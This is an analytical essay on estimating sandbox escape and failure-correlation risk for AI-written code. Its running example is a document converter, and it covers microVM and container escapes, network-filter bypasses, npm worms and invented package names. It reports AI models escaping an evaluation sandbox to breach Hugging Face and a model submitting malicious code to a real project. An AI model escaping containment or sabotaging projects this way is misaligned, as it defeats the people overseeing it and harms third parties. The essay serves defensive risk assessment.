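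This was a single computer running an older Linux release, with some processor protections switched off. The engineer restarted it whenever it froze, and nobody was trying to stop the model. An attacker who repeatedly crashed a company's server would probably attract attention.

The model also tried to escape from Firecracker, a program for running microVMs that exposes very little to the code inside. It froze the computer by exploiting kernel flaws that already had fixes, but didn't get out. The engineer thought the model might have succeeded with more time, but considered Firecracker a much harder target.

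### The record by kind of isolation

Flaws in real products since 2025 also suggest that sharing a kernel is a serious weakness. Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw made public in 2026, let any user of a machine become its administrator on almost every distribution released since 2017. According to Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes, the risk was highest for services where several customers' programs shared a kernel, including some sandboxes for AI-written code. Firecracker, gVisor and Cloudflare Workers were unaffected. An easy-to-use exploit was already public, so Bugcrowd advised patching within 24 hours wherever untrusted code could reach the flaw.

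Researchers keep finding new flaws of this kind. Contestants at a hacking event demonstrated 11 previously unknown flaws in cloud software, one of which let them escape a container through the kernel (CyberMaterial's *Zeroday Cloud awards big bug bounty*).

A browser puts its page-drawing process inside a second sandbox that the operating system enforces. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that combined four flaws and got through both layers. A result like this shows that the attack is possible, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of failed attempts.

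How often language-level sandboxes fail depends heavily on the engine that runs the code, as Cloudflare's warning about workerd suggests. Some teams use an even weaker restriction, a list of commands that an agent may not run. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a test of 1,709 such lists from public projects. Depending on the kind of bypass, between 69% and 98.6% of the lists had gaps. If the team's "sandbox" is only a list of forbidden commands, the approver should set e at or near one.

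Hardened microVMs have the best record here, though they have failed too. Vercel, a cloud company, runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs. In August 2026 it offered researchers up to $50,000 for each flaw that let someone break out of them or get past the network filter, from a pool of $1 million, and paid only when researchers demonstrated the breach (Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026)).

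In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo reports that Vercel rated one finding critical. Yibelo's team found the flaw within three days, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing much of the reasoning. The flaw was in the host's Linux kernel, in the networking code that handles the data each microVM sends. The team saw no misconfiguration in Vercel's setup.

The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Yibelo showed that code in a microVM on Vercel's live service could read small pieces of the host's memory any number of times. Yibelo crashed and took over a host only in the laboratory, on machines set up to resemble Vercel's. Vercel said that no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets, and there were no known attacks. The kernel's maintainers still rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. Almost every large cloud uses the same part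 of the kernel to separate customers, so a company that moved the converter to another provider might well have had the same problem.

One customer's data can also be exposed to another without anyone breaking into the host. In September Cloudflare (2026) disclosed a flaw in its container service that could expose data left on a disk by an earlier workload, possibly another customer's. Isolation depended on the provider making old data unreadable before reusing the disk. The converter's team should check whether its own temporary files are made unreadable before their disk space is reused, because they may contain payroll data.

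### Network restrictions fail separately

Network limits depend on a separate mechanism, so they can fail even while the virtual machine holds. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, Vercel, August 2026) argues that bypassing these limits can amount to a sandbox escape. Under the definition, a bypass counts as an escape if the sandbox was supposed to block the destination.

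Two months later, a security startup called AIR found that code in Vercel Sandbox could get data past the network filter by causing an approved server to contact an unapproved one (Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). The filter didn't catch this because the sandbox never contacted the attacker's server directly. Its design relied on approved servers not passing data on. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, but couldn't rule it out. In mid-October Vercel had no patch and, according to AIR, didn't yet know how to make one.

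Other products have had failures of the same general kind:

- Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents' code, had a sandbox mode that blocked general internet access but left another network path open. Researchers used it to send data out. Amazon's documentation now describes the mode as having "limited external network access" (VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*).
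- Claude Code's sandbox had at least two flaws that undermined its network restrictions, one of which appeared only under certain configurations (VPN Central's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code*).
- Docker Sandboxes remembered which services a developer had allowed an add-on to contact, but didn't check them again on later runs. A malicious update to the add-on could therefore send the developer's keys to an attacker. The flaw arrived in version 0.43.0, and Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November (SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026)).

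The most serious known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models were working in a restricted environment for evaluations. They combined eight or nine previously unknown flaws in a package server, got out through network access that the environment permitted, and eventually broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Firerun and Yibelo both describe the incident). This was not a planned test of a sandbox.

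The earlier recommendation to cut off the converter's internet access is still good advice, but these failures mean that the harm it prevents depends on the network filter. The approver should estimate e twice, once for code taking over the host and once for data getting past the filter. A converter that needs no network access has an advantage, because the team can remove the connection instead of relying on a list of approved destinations.

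### Whether the supply of flaws will run out

People who trust sandboxes can reasonably reply that AI models find existing flaws in a boundary rather than create new ones, so every flaw that developers fix leaves one fewer for attackers. If developers search with the same models, boundaries could become much stronger.

There is good evidence that developers can search for flaws on a large scale. In one run costing $1.2 million, OpenAI's agents confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary program gain administrator rights, and wrote a patch for each (OpenAI, *A thousand fewer paths to root*). The agents also built a working exploit for every flaw, at an average cost of roughly $1,280 (Kovacs, 2026, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*). Many of these flaws may be unreachable from inside a well-configured container, so 948 is not a count of container escapes.

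The run was good news for defenders in the long term, but it also showed that unknown flaws have become easy to find. OpenAI used an unreleased model, and criminals may not have an equally good one yet. About a third of the flaws were already under public discussion (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*), so an attacker could have learned of those without searching the kernel.

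There is also little sign that nearly all the flaws have been found. OpenAI found that stronger models discover more flaws, so a future model will probably find some that this one missed. New releases add flaws too, as Docker's did. A patch protects the converter only after a maintainer accepts it, the Linux distribution ships it and the team installs it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, which describes a project to fix open-source software, warns that AI models produce many false alarms and can add to maintainers' already overwhelming backlog. Engineers at Trail of Bits check every report by hand before it goes to a maintainer.

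Another fair objection is that small, hardened boundaries do better. Before Vercel's public challenge, its technology chief had an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) attack the company's sandbox, and the model didn't escape (ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*). Firecracker also withstood the Trail of Bits test, and Copy Fail didn't affect it. These results are a good reason to choose a microVM over a container, and they justify a lower e. But the boundary also includes the large Linux kernel underneath, which is where PwnEscape was, so a team that counts only Firecracker's own code will underestimate what it relies on.

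### Why none of this gives a yearly rate

Calculating e from experience requires knowing how many attackers took over sandboxed components and how many of those attackers then escaped. None of the sources above gives either number.

The benchmark measures how often a model succeeds when a weakness is certain to exist. Trail of Bits tested one computer with no defenders. Counts of published flaws don't measure how often the boundary fails either, because a flaw can exist for years without anyone using it and the count depends on how hard people looked. At Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest in May 2026, researchers had demonstrated 39 previously unknown flaws by the start of the third day (Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*), and the total reached 47. Those numbers partly reflect the prizes and the choice of targets. Rashidi found that researchers have almost never compared ways of isolating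 agents on a shared benchmark, so it is also hard to compare products.

A report of no known attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because an attacker who escapes may leave no sign. Docker's logs, for instance, didn't record that a key had gone out with a request.

A large company might be able to use its own records to bound e. If it has seen n takeovers of similar components and none led to an escape, a common statistical rule puts the upper 95% limit on e at about 3/n. The limit would be 10% with 30 takeovers, but 100% with only three, which is no help. Few teams will have 30 cases, and the rule assumes that they would have noticed an escape and that future attackers will be like past ones. The last assumption looks particularly weak now that models are improving quickly.

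### How to set a range anyway

The approver can estimate each kind of failure and combine them. Let t be the chance that the attacker tries to escape at all. Let m, k and u be the chances that an attempt would succeed through a misconfiguration, a known flaw and an unknown flaw. Then:

e = t × [1 − (1 − m)(1 − k)(1 − u)]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the three routes works. The formula treats the routes as independent, which is only roughly true.

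A low value for t might be 30%, because many attackers would be satisfied with the files the converter can already read. The high value should be 100%, since an attempt with an AI agent may cost only a few dollars.

To estimate m, someone has to inspect the sandbox's settings, ideally with the small test program described earlier for checking privileges. Until then, 5% to 30% seems a fair guess for a container set up by a busy team, or by a model on their behalf. If the approver already knows of a serious misconfiguration, m should be close to 100%.

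k depends mainly on how long fixes take to arrive. If one flaw with a usable exploit appears each year and the host stays exposed for 15 days, it is vulnerable for 4% of the year. With two flaws and 30 days each, the figure is 16%. If the host is exposed for only two days per flaw, the range falls to about 0.5% to 1%. The count should start when the flaw becomes public, because starting when the distribution releases an update would leave out the delay that Trail of Bits ran into.

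There is very little evidence for estimating u. For a container, the example below uses 1% for attackers who depend on public tools and 30% for attackers with a strong AI model and some patience. For a hardened microVM, it uses 0.1% to 5%. These figures are judgements, and an approver with better information should replace them.

| Setup | m | k | u | Resulting e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container, settings unchecked, slow patching | 5–30% | 4–16% | 1–30% | 3–59% |
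| Container, settings checked, exposed for two days per flaw | 1–3% | 0.5–1% | 1–30% | 0.7–33% |
| MicroVM, with the same checks and patching | 1–3% | 0.5–1% | 0.1–5% | 0.5–9% |

Although its ranges are wide, the table helps show where effort would be useful. Checking the settings and promptly applying patches reduces the low estimate to about a quarter of what it was. The high estimate for the container stays at 33% because it comes mostly from unknown flaws, which the team can't patch. Only switching to a microVM brings the high estimate below 10%.

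The approver doesn't need an exact value of e if the whole range leads to the same decision. Suppose an attacker exploits the converter once every ten years on average, and review would prevent half of those attacks. Suppose also that H_in is $20,000, H_out is $1 million and carefully reviewing every release costs $6,000 a year. Review is worth $1,000 + $50,000 × e a year, which equals its cost when e is 10%. The whole range for the microVM is below 10%, so review doesn't pay for itself there by preventing attacks. The range for either container extends well above 10%, so the approver should keep the review or ask for a stronger sandbox. These figures cover only exploited bugs, not wrong invoice amounts.

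## Check whether the code and the boundary fail together

The converter's team may also defend its request by arguing that if the code has a 1% chance of a serious flaw and the sandbox has a 1% chance of letting an attacker out, the chance of both is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. This is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that a flaw in the code doesn't make a sandbox failure more likely. If the same thing causes both, the chance of both could be as high as 1%, 100 times the team's figure.

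People who know that the code and the sandbox may fail together sometimes multiply their failure probabilities anyway, using pessimistic figures. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* describes this as an informal approach that relies on the hope that the pessimism will outweigh any dependence. The amount of pessimism needed depends on what the two failures have in common.

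### What goes wrong when a team multiplies averages

Suppose a large company has two kinds of project. In hurried projects, the code and the sandbox settings each have a 50% chance of being bad. In careful projects, each has a 1% chance. Within each kind, whether the code is bad is independent of whether the settings are bad.

| Projects | Share of all projects | Bad code | Bad settings | Both bad |
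|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 10% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

Multiplying the averages gives 5.9% × 5.9%, or about 0.35%. The true figure is 2.5%, about seven times higher, and almost all of it comes from the hurried projects.

Multiplying works within each row, so an approver who knew that a project was careful could safely multiply. Usually the approver doesn't know, and then bad code is evidence that the settings are bad too. Finding bad code raises the chance that the project was hurried from 10% to 85%, and the chance that its settings are bad from 5.9% to 43%.

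In the loss formula, e applies only after someone has exploited a flaw, so the approver needs the figure for projects with exploitable code, which may be much higher than the company's average. In the earlier cost example, a review costing $6,000 a year was worth $1,000 + $50,000 × e. Suppose an attacker always escapes if the settings are bad and never escapes otherwise. At the average of 5.9%, review is worth $3,950 and the team would skip it. At 43%, it is worth about $22,000.

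Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two failures have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their correlation is ρ, the chance of both is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If code and sandbox failures are uncorrelated, the chance of both is the product of their probabilities. But if each probability is 1%, a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance of both from 0.01% to about 0.11%, an 11-fold increase. The rarer the failures, the more a small correlation matters, so multiplying the probabilities is especially risky when a team claims that both its code and its sandbox are very good.

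### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Engineers ran into this problem long before AI wrote code. One way to make software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions, and take a majority vote. Early advocates assumed that the versions would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they usually won't, even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the share of programmers whose version would fail on it. Then:

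1. Two versions chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ².
2. Over all the inputs that arrive in normal use, the chance that both fail is the average of θ².
3. The average of θ² equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs.

Multiplying the two failure rates gives the square of the average failure rate but leaves out its variance across inputs. The versions fail independently only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

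The company example has the same structure, with projects in place of inputs. The variance between hurried and careful projects is 0.0216, and adding it to the product of 0.0035 gives the true figure of 0.025. If the code and the settings had different chances of being bad, the missing term would be the covariance of those chances, which measures how far they rise and fall together.

The covariance would instead be negative if the company always put its worst code in its strongest sandbox, and multiplying would then overstate the risk. A team that chose a microVM because nobody had read the code could fairly argue this, but the converter's team can't, because it chose an ordinary container.

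Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested in the 1980s whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

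The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all appeared in programs from both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases.

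Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small problem and might not extend to others. They concluded that extra versions may help less than the theory predicted, not that they are useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five agent systems running 23 models wrote programs in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry tests. Two or more of those programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the agents had made the same geometry mistake. They needed the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages, so using another language didn't prevent it.

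Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. A sandbox that partly shares its failures with the code can likewise be worth having, as long as nobody multiplies the two failure rates as if they were independent.

### When a simple sandbox makes multiplication safe

These programs all did the same job, whereas a sandbox does a different and often much simpler job than the code inside it. A container doesn't need to interpret tables or fonts, so it can't share the converter's bugs in handling them. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that such simplicity can make multiplication valid.

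Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that could each shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults, so it was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that engineers might have been able to argue that it had no design faults.

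Let pA be the chance that the complex system fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let pB be the chance that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The chance that both fail on a random demand is then at most pA × pB, for these reasons:

1. A perfect system never fails, so both systems can fail only if the simple one is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does.
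3. Whether the simple system is perfect is a fact about its whole design, and it doesn't change from one demand to the next. If pA and pB are known, that fact gives no information about whether the complex system will fail on this particular demand.
4. The chance that the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect is therefore pA × pB.

Eckhardt and Lee's difficult inputs don't invalidate this argument, because pB is the probability that B has a design fault at all, not a failure rate over inputs. If engineers had put that probability at 1% for the Sizewell backup, the bound would have been one in 100,000.

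For the converter, a demand is an uploaded document and the simple system is the sandbox. The bound covers only harm outside the boundary, and it is useful only if pB is well below 100%, which requires a sandbox small enough to examine thoroughly. Given how many flaws OpenAI's agents found in the Linux kernel, nobody could seriously claim that an ordinary container is probably perfect. With pB near 100%, the bound is about pA, so the container barely lowers it, although it will still stop some attacks.

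A small, well-specified sandbox could justify some confidence that it is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby would look for a precise specification, a formal proof that the software meets it, and tests without any failures, since a single failure disproves perfection. The team could also narrow the claim. "This process has no network connection" is much easier to check than "this filter blocks every unapproved destination".

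An approver also has to estimate pA and pB, and doubts about one may extend to the other. If the converter fails a test because its developers misunderstood what it was supposed to do, they may have built the sandbox on the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for the chance of a fault common to both systems:

Chance that both fail ≤ C + pA × pB

For systems like the one at Sizewell, they suggest that C could be one in 100,000. That would be very optimistic for a container whose settings came from the same prompt as the code. If C is 1%, improving the code or the sandbox can't bring the bound below 1% unless it also removes the common cause.

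For an approver, the bound's most serious limitation is that it assumes random demands, as do Eckhardt and Lee's model and Knight and Leveson's experiment. Attackers search for a document that causes a failure and can then upload it repeatedly. One of Knight and Leveson's programs failed on only two of its million inputs, but someone who knew either input could make it fail every time. If the converter has any exploitable flaw, pA is effectively 100% for a capable attacker, and the bound becomes pB.

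The converter may have no exploitable flaw at all, as the team might reply. But that would be a fact about the whole program, just as perfection is a fact about the whole sandbox. The proof doesn't show that two such facts are independent, and they weren't in the company example.

### One model writing the code, the tests and the settings

*KubeCap* (2026), which presents a way to reduce container privileges, notes that developers often grant containers too many privileges to avoid complicated debugging of permissions. Developers rushed enough to do this may not have checked the code carefully either.

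The same AI model may write the code, its tests and the sandbox settings, perhaps in one session. Suppose someone tells it that the converter "needs access to customers' files". The model might write code that can open the whole storage area, a test that expects this to work, and settings that allow it. Every test would pass, and the sandbox would enforce the wrong policy.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured part of this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for short programming tasks, then had the same models write tests for them. Tests written in the same session as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new session from the task description alone caught about 25%. In both cases the tests ran more than 95% of the lines on average, so high coverage was not a sign that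 the tests would catch the faults. Asking the model to reason step by step about code it could see didn't close the gap.

The researchers had removed the faults that were easiest to detect, so these percentages are probably too low for faults in general. The comparison is more informative, and it suggests that a team should hide the code from whoever or whatever writes the tests.

Models also write weak settings. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran three security scanners on 1,196 deployment files written by models and 634 written by people. Among files of similar size, the models' files had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource. The gap was widest, at 4.9 times, in the simplest files, which created a single resource. A small service like the converter may need only a simple file. However, about half of the prompts explicitly asked for something insecure. The gap remained when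 Shaw excluded those prompts, but too few neutral prompts were left to show what models do by default.

None of this proves that bad code and bad settings occur in the same projects. The closest evidence is about flaws within the code. *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code* (Peng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) looked for nine kinds of security flaw in 3,700 short programs written by five small open models, and found that different kinds tended to appear together. Of the programs with weak cryptography, 57% also had a password or key written into the code, about 2.2 times the overall rate. Prompts about unrestricted file uploads, which are relevant here because the converter accepts uploads, led to the widest variety of flaws, with an average of 5.2 of the nine kinds appearing somewhere in the models' answers. A language model judged the programs, so some of these findings may be wrong,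 but they fit Eckhardt and Lee's idea that certain tasks are hard for everyone.

*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) warns that shared habits can also help attackers: if one model writes many applications, its habits can make hidden flaws predictable to someone who has never seen the code. The attacker's inputs are then even less random. For a deliberately planted flaw, the calculation doesn't hold at all, because whoever plants it can choose one that fits a gap in the boundary.

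### Whether a second model would fail differently

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that having another company's model write the settings or review the code helps, but less than a team might hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on standard test questions and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no direct connection between the models. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

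Code shows a similar pattern. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests for automation scripts, and only three of the vulnerabilities it found were unique to one model. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. In 66% of solution pairs, both solutions failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. The figure was 72% on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed value, where attackers often look for flaws.

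Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much a majority vote helped. Voting among three solutions that didn't all come from one model gave 44% of the improvement that fully independent solutions would have given, compared with only 27% for three from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. A team that asks one model to "act as a security expert" and check its own work should therefore expect less benefit than if another model checked it.

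It isn't clear whether better models will help. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, which seems to contradict the 2025 result. The two studies used different tasks, and most of the models in both are now old.

A team would probably gain more from choosing an accurate reviewer model than from choosing one from a different family. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge whether statements were true, using signals from inside the models. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the signals.

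Adding more models also has limits. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics questions. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the questions, more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs. The result rests on only 17 questions, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, a team that knows how often any two of its AI reviewers miss the same flaw could seriously underestimate how often all of them miss it.

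These studies mostly gave every model the same question. Writing a converter and writing its sandbox settings are different tasks, so errors in the two may be less correlated than the errors in these studies, and none of the figures here can be used directly in the formula.

### How to make the failures more independent

The most effective change is probably to have a platform team, rather than each project, choose the sandbox settings for every component. A hurried project then gets the same boundary as a careful one. Suppose the platform team is no better than average and has a 5.9% chance of getting the settings wrong, whatever the quality of the code. Because the two failures are now independent, their probabilities can be multiplied, and the chance that a project has both bad code and bad settings falls from 2.5% to 0.35%.

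This creates a different risk, since one mistake by the platform team could expose every component at once. The company therefore has to test the shared settings much more thoroughly than it would test the settings for one project. It also has to watch for exceptions. The teams that ask for extra privileges may be the ones with no time to find out what their code needs, and each exception would bring back some of the correlation.

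If the company has no platform team, someone other than the author of the code should write the settings. A person is a good choice because the settings for a small service are usually short and might take a few minutes to read. If a model has to write them, it should be a different model in a new session, and it should work from a written list of what the component may do, without seeing the code. The same goes for the tests.

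Someone should also test the boundary separately, for example with the small test program described earlier. Whoever writes that program should work from the intended policy, because a test based on the settings would only confirm that the boundary enforces them.

Such a test lowers the risk without making the failures independent. If it caught 90% of the bad settings in every kind of project, the chance of both failures would fall from 2.5% to 0.25%, but multiplying the new averages would still give a figure seven times too low. The kind of test also matters. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make separate versions more reliable but less diverse. A company that used one scanner for both code and settings could leave the same gaps in both.

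For the converter, the approver can start by asking who wrote the container's settings. If the model that wrote the code also wrote the settings, the approver should put m, the chance of a misconfiguration, at or above the top of the earlier 5% to 30% range until someone has tested the boundary. If a platform team owns the settings and someone else has tested them, the low figure of 1% to 3% is reasonable even though nobody has read the converter's code.

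## Find every place the code runs outside the sandbox

The converter's container confines it in production, but the code also runs on developers' laptops and on the build server, the machine that turns source code into a finished release. Those places often hold more valuable credentials than production does. For a typical small service, the list might look like this:

| Where the code runs | What it can usually reach | Does the production sandbox apply? |
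|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine, while an agent writes and tries the code | The developer's files, saved logins and other projects | No |
| Installation of outside packages | Everything open to whoever runs the installation | No |
| Build server | Credentials for publishing software and changing cloud services | No |
| Automated tests | Usually the same as the build server | Rarely |
| Staging, a rehearsal copy of production | Test data, and sometimes copies of customers' data | Only if staging uses the same settings |
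| Production | The privileges the approver has already listed | Yes |
| Debugging on a laptop | The developer's files and saved logins | No |
| Another product that reuses the code | Whatever that product can reach | Only if someone sets it up again there |

The list extends a little past the converter's retirement, because its credentials keep working until someone cancels them, and its source stays in the repository, where others can copy it.

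Debugging is easy to forget. Suppose a customer reports a spreadsheet that crashes the converter, and a developer downloads it and runs the converter on a laptop to see why. If the file is malicious, it can take over the converter, which on the laptop has access to all the developer's logins. The production sandbox doesn't protect the laptop, though reviewing the converter's code might have prevented the attack.

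### Packages that stole credentials during installation

Most software depends on packages that other people wrote. JavaScript developers get most of theirs from a public registry called npm, and Python developers use a similar one called PyPI. Until July 2026, npm by default let a package run its own script on any machine that installed it, and attackers often exploited this.

The best-known case is Shai-Hulud, a worm that had infected more than 500 npm packages by September 2025. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, describes the sequence:

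1. The worm searched the infected machine for credentials, especially those for GitHub, where many developers keep their code, and for the large cloud services.
2. It sent them to the attacker and also posted them in a public GitHub repository.
3. It logged in to npm as the developer, added itself to the developer's other packages and published them.

Anyone who installed one of those packages could become the next victim. Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* reports Wiz's figures on where one wave of the worm found secrets. About 23% of the affected environments were developers' own machines, and the rest were build servers.

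A descendant of the worm hit TanStack, a family of web development packages, on 11 May 2026. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. By the end of the day, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, including the official packages of several companies. The attackers got their own code to run inside TanStack's build process and took its temporary publishing credential, so they didn't need to steal a password first. They were able to publish even though TanStack's tests failed that day and prevented its normal publishing step from running.

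ChainDrop, another variant, began to spread on 4 August 2026. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported more than 430 infected packages, and CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* later reported at least 868. The worm typically ran before installation finished, and Microsoft points out that this could be before any tests or conventional security checks began. It stole credentials for npm, GitHub and cloud services, and used some of them to look up more secrets.

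A container around the finished application could not have stopped these thefts, because they happened before the application was finished. If the converter's team had installed an infected package, the worm could have sent off the build server's credentials while the server was still building the container. A microVM in production would not have prevented this either. The thief might also be able to change the production sandbox, since a build server often has the credentials to replace a container or loosen its settings.

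The loss formula therefore applies separately to each place the code runs. Suppose again that an attacker exploits the converter in production once every ten years, that H_in is $20,000 and H_out is $1 million, and that e is 5%. The expected loss in production is $7,000 a year. Now suppose that a malicious package reaches the build server once every 50 years and costs the company $1 million. That adds $20,000 a year, and a perfect production sandbox would lower the total only from $27,000 to $22,000.

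These attacks are a weaker argument for reading the converter's own code. A reviewer would have seen only the name of a familiar package, and the malicious version might have come out after the review. Tracing dependencies is the part of review that helps here, provided the team doesn't accept new versions automatically.

### Packages that don't exist yet

AI-written code adds its own dependency risk, known as slopsquatting. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register a package under such a name and wait for someone to install it.

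Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 about 40,000 programming questions. Invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned, and 2.2% to 3.4% of their answers contained at least one. An earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024 found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the open models have caught up but the best commercial ones have hardly improved. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

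People registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, at least one of them with malware. If about 3% of answers contain an invented name and 1% of those names get registered, roughly three answers in 10,000 would point to a package a stranger had just created, and many of those packages may be harmless. The risk is small for one converter but grows for a company that generates code all day. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

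Churilov didn't test coding agents that can look up a package before using it, and they may do much better. But checking that a name exists isn't enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names suggested by small models running on a developer's own machine already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes. Churilov's rates leave out this kind of mistake because they count a name as invented only if nobody had registered it when the model suggested it. Someone should check that each new dependency is the package the code needs, which might take a few minutes for a component as small as the converter.

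The model can also be a more direct risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project during a July 2026 test with safety filters disabled. The project's developer rejected the code and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but the case suggests that a model may need to be sandboxed while it writes code.

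### Sandboxing development and the build

The converter's team can reply that sandboxes also work outside production. It could install packages and run tests in a disposable virtual machine that holds no credentials and can contact only the package registry, which would leave little for an infected package to steal. If the team can show that it already works this way, the approver should lower the estimated loss for installation and testing.

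Package managers have also become safer. On 8 July 2026 npm released version 12, which no longer runs installation scripts unless the developer approves them. GitHub (2026), which runs npm, had announced that this version would also stop fetching packages directly from code repositories by default, as the malicious TanStack packages had relied on npm to do. Gooding (2026) points out in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation. On a machine with the new defaults, ChainDrop's installation script would not have run without the developer's approval.

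But a package's code also runs when a program loads it. On 14 July, six days after the npm release, attackers published five malicious versions of packages from AsyncAPI, a set of tools for describing how programs communicate. According to Microsoft (2026), the malware started as soon as a program loaded one of the packages, so blocking installation scripts did not stop it. It included disabled code for stealing credentials, which the attackers could have turned on later. Another package, indexed-btree, hid its malware in an ordinary function and had millions of downloads before npm removed it (The Hacker News, *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal*, 2026).

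The production container helps against this kind of malware, but only in production. The converter's tests load the same packages on the build server, and a developer loads them on a laptop.

Even a well-sandboxed build leaves some risks. An attacker could steal the credential used to publish the finished converter, as the TanStack attackers did from the build process itself. The team can reduce this risk by publishing from a separate machine that never runs outside packages, but malicious code could still alter the converter during the build. The altered version would then go into production with every privilege the converter is supposed to have. The container would enforce its limits but wouldn't prevent harm within them.

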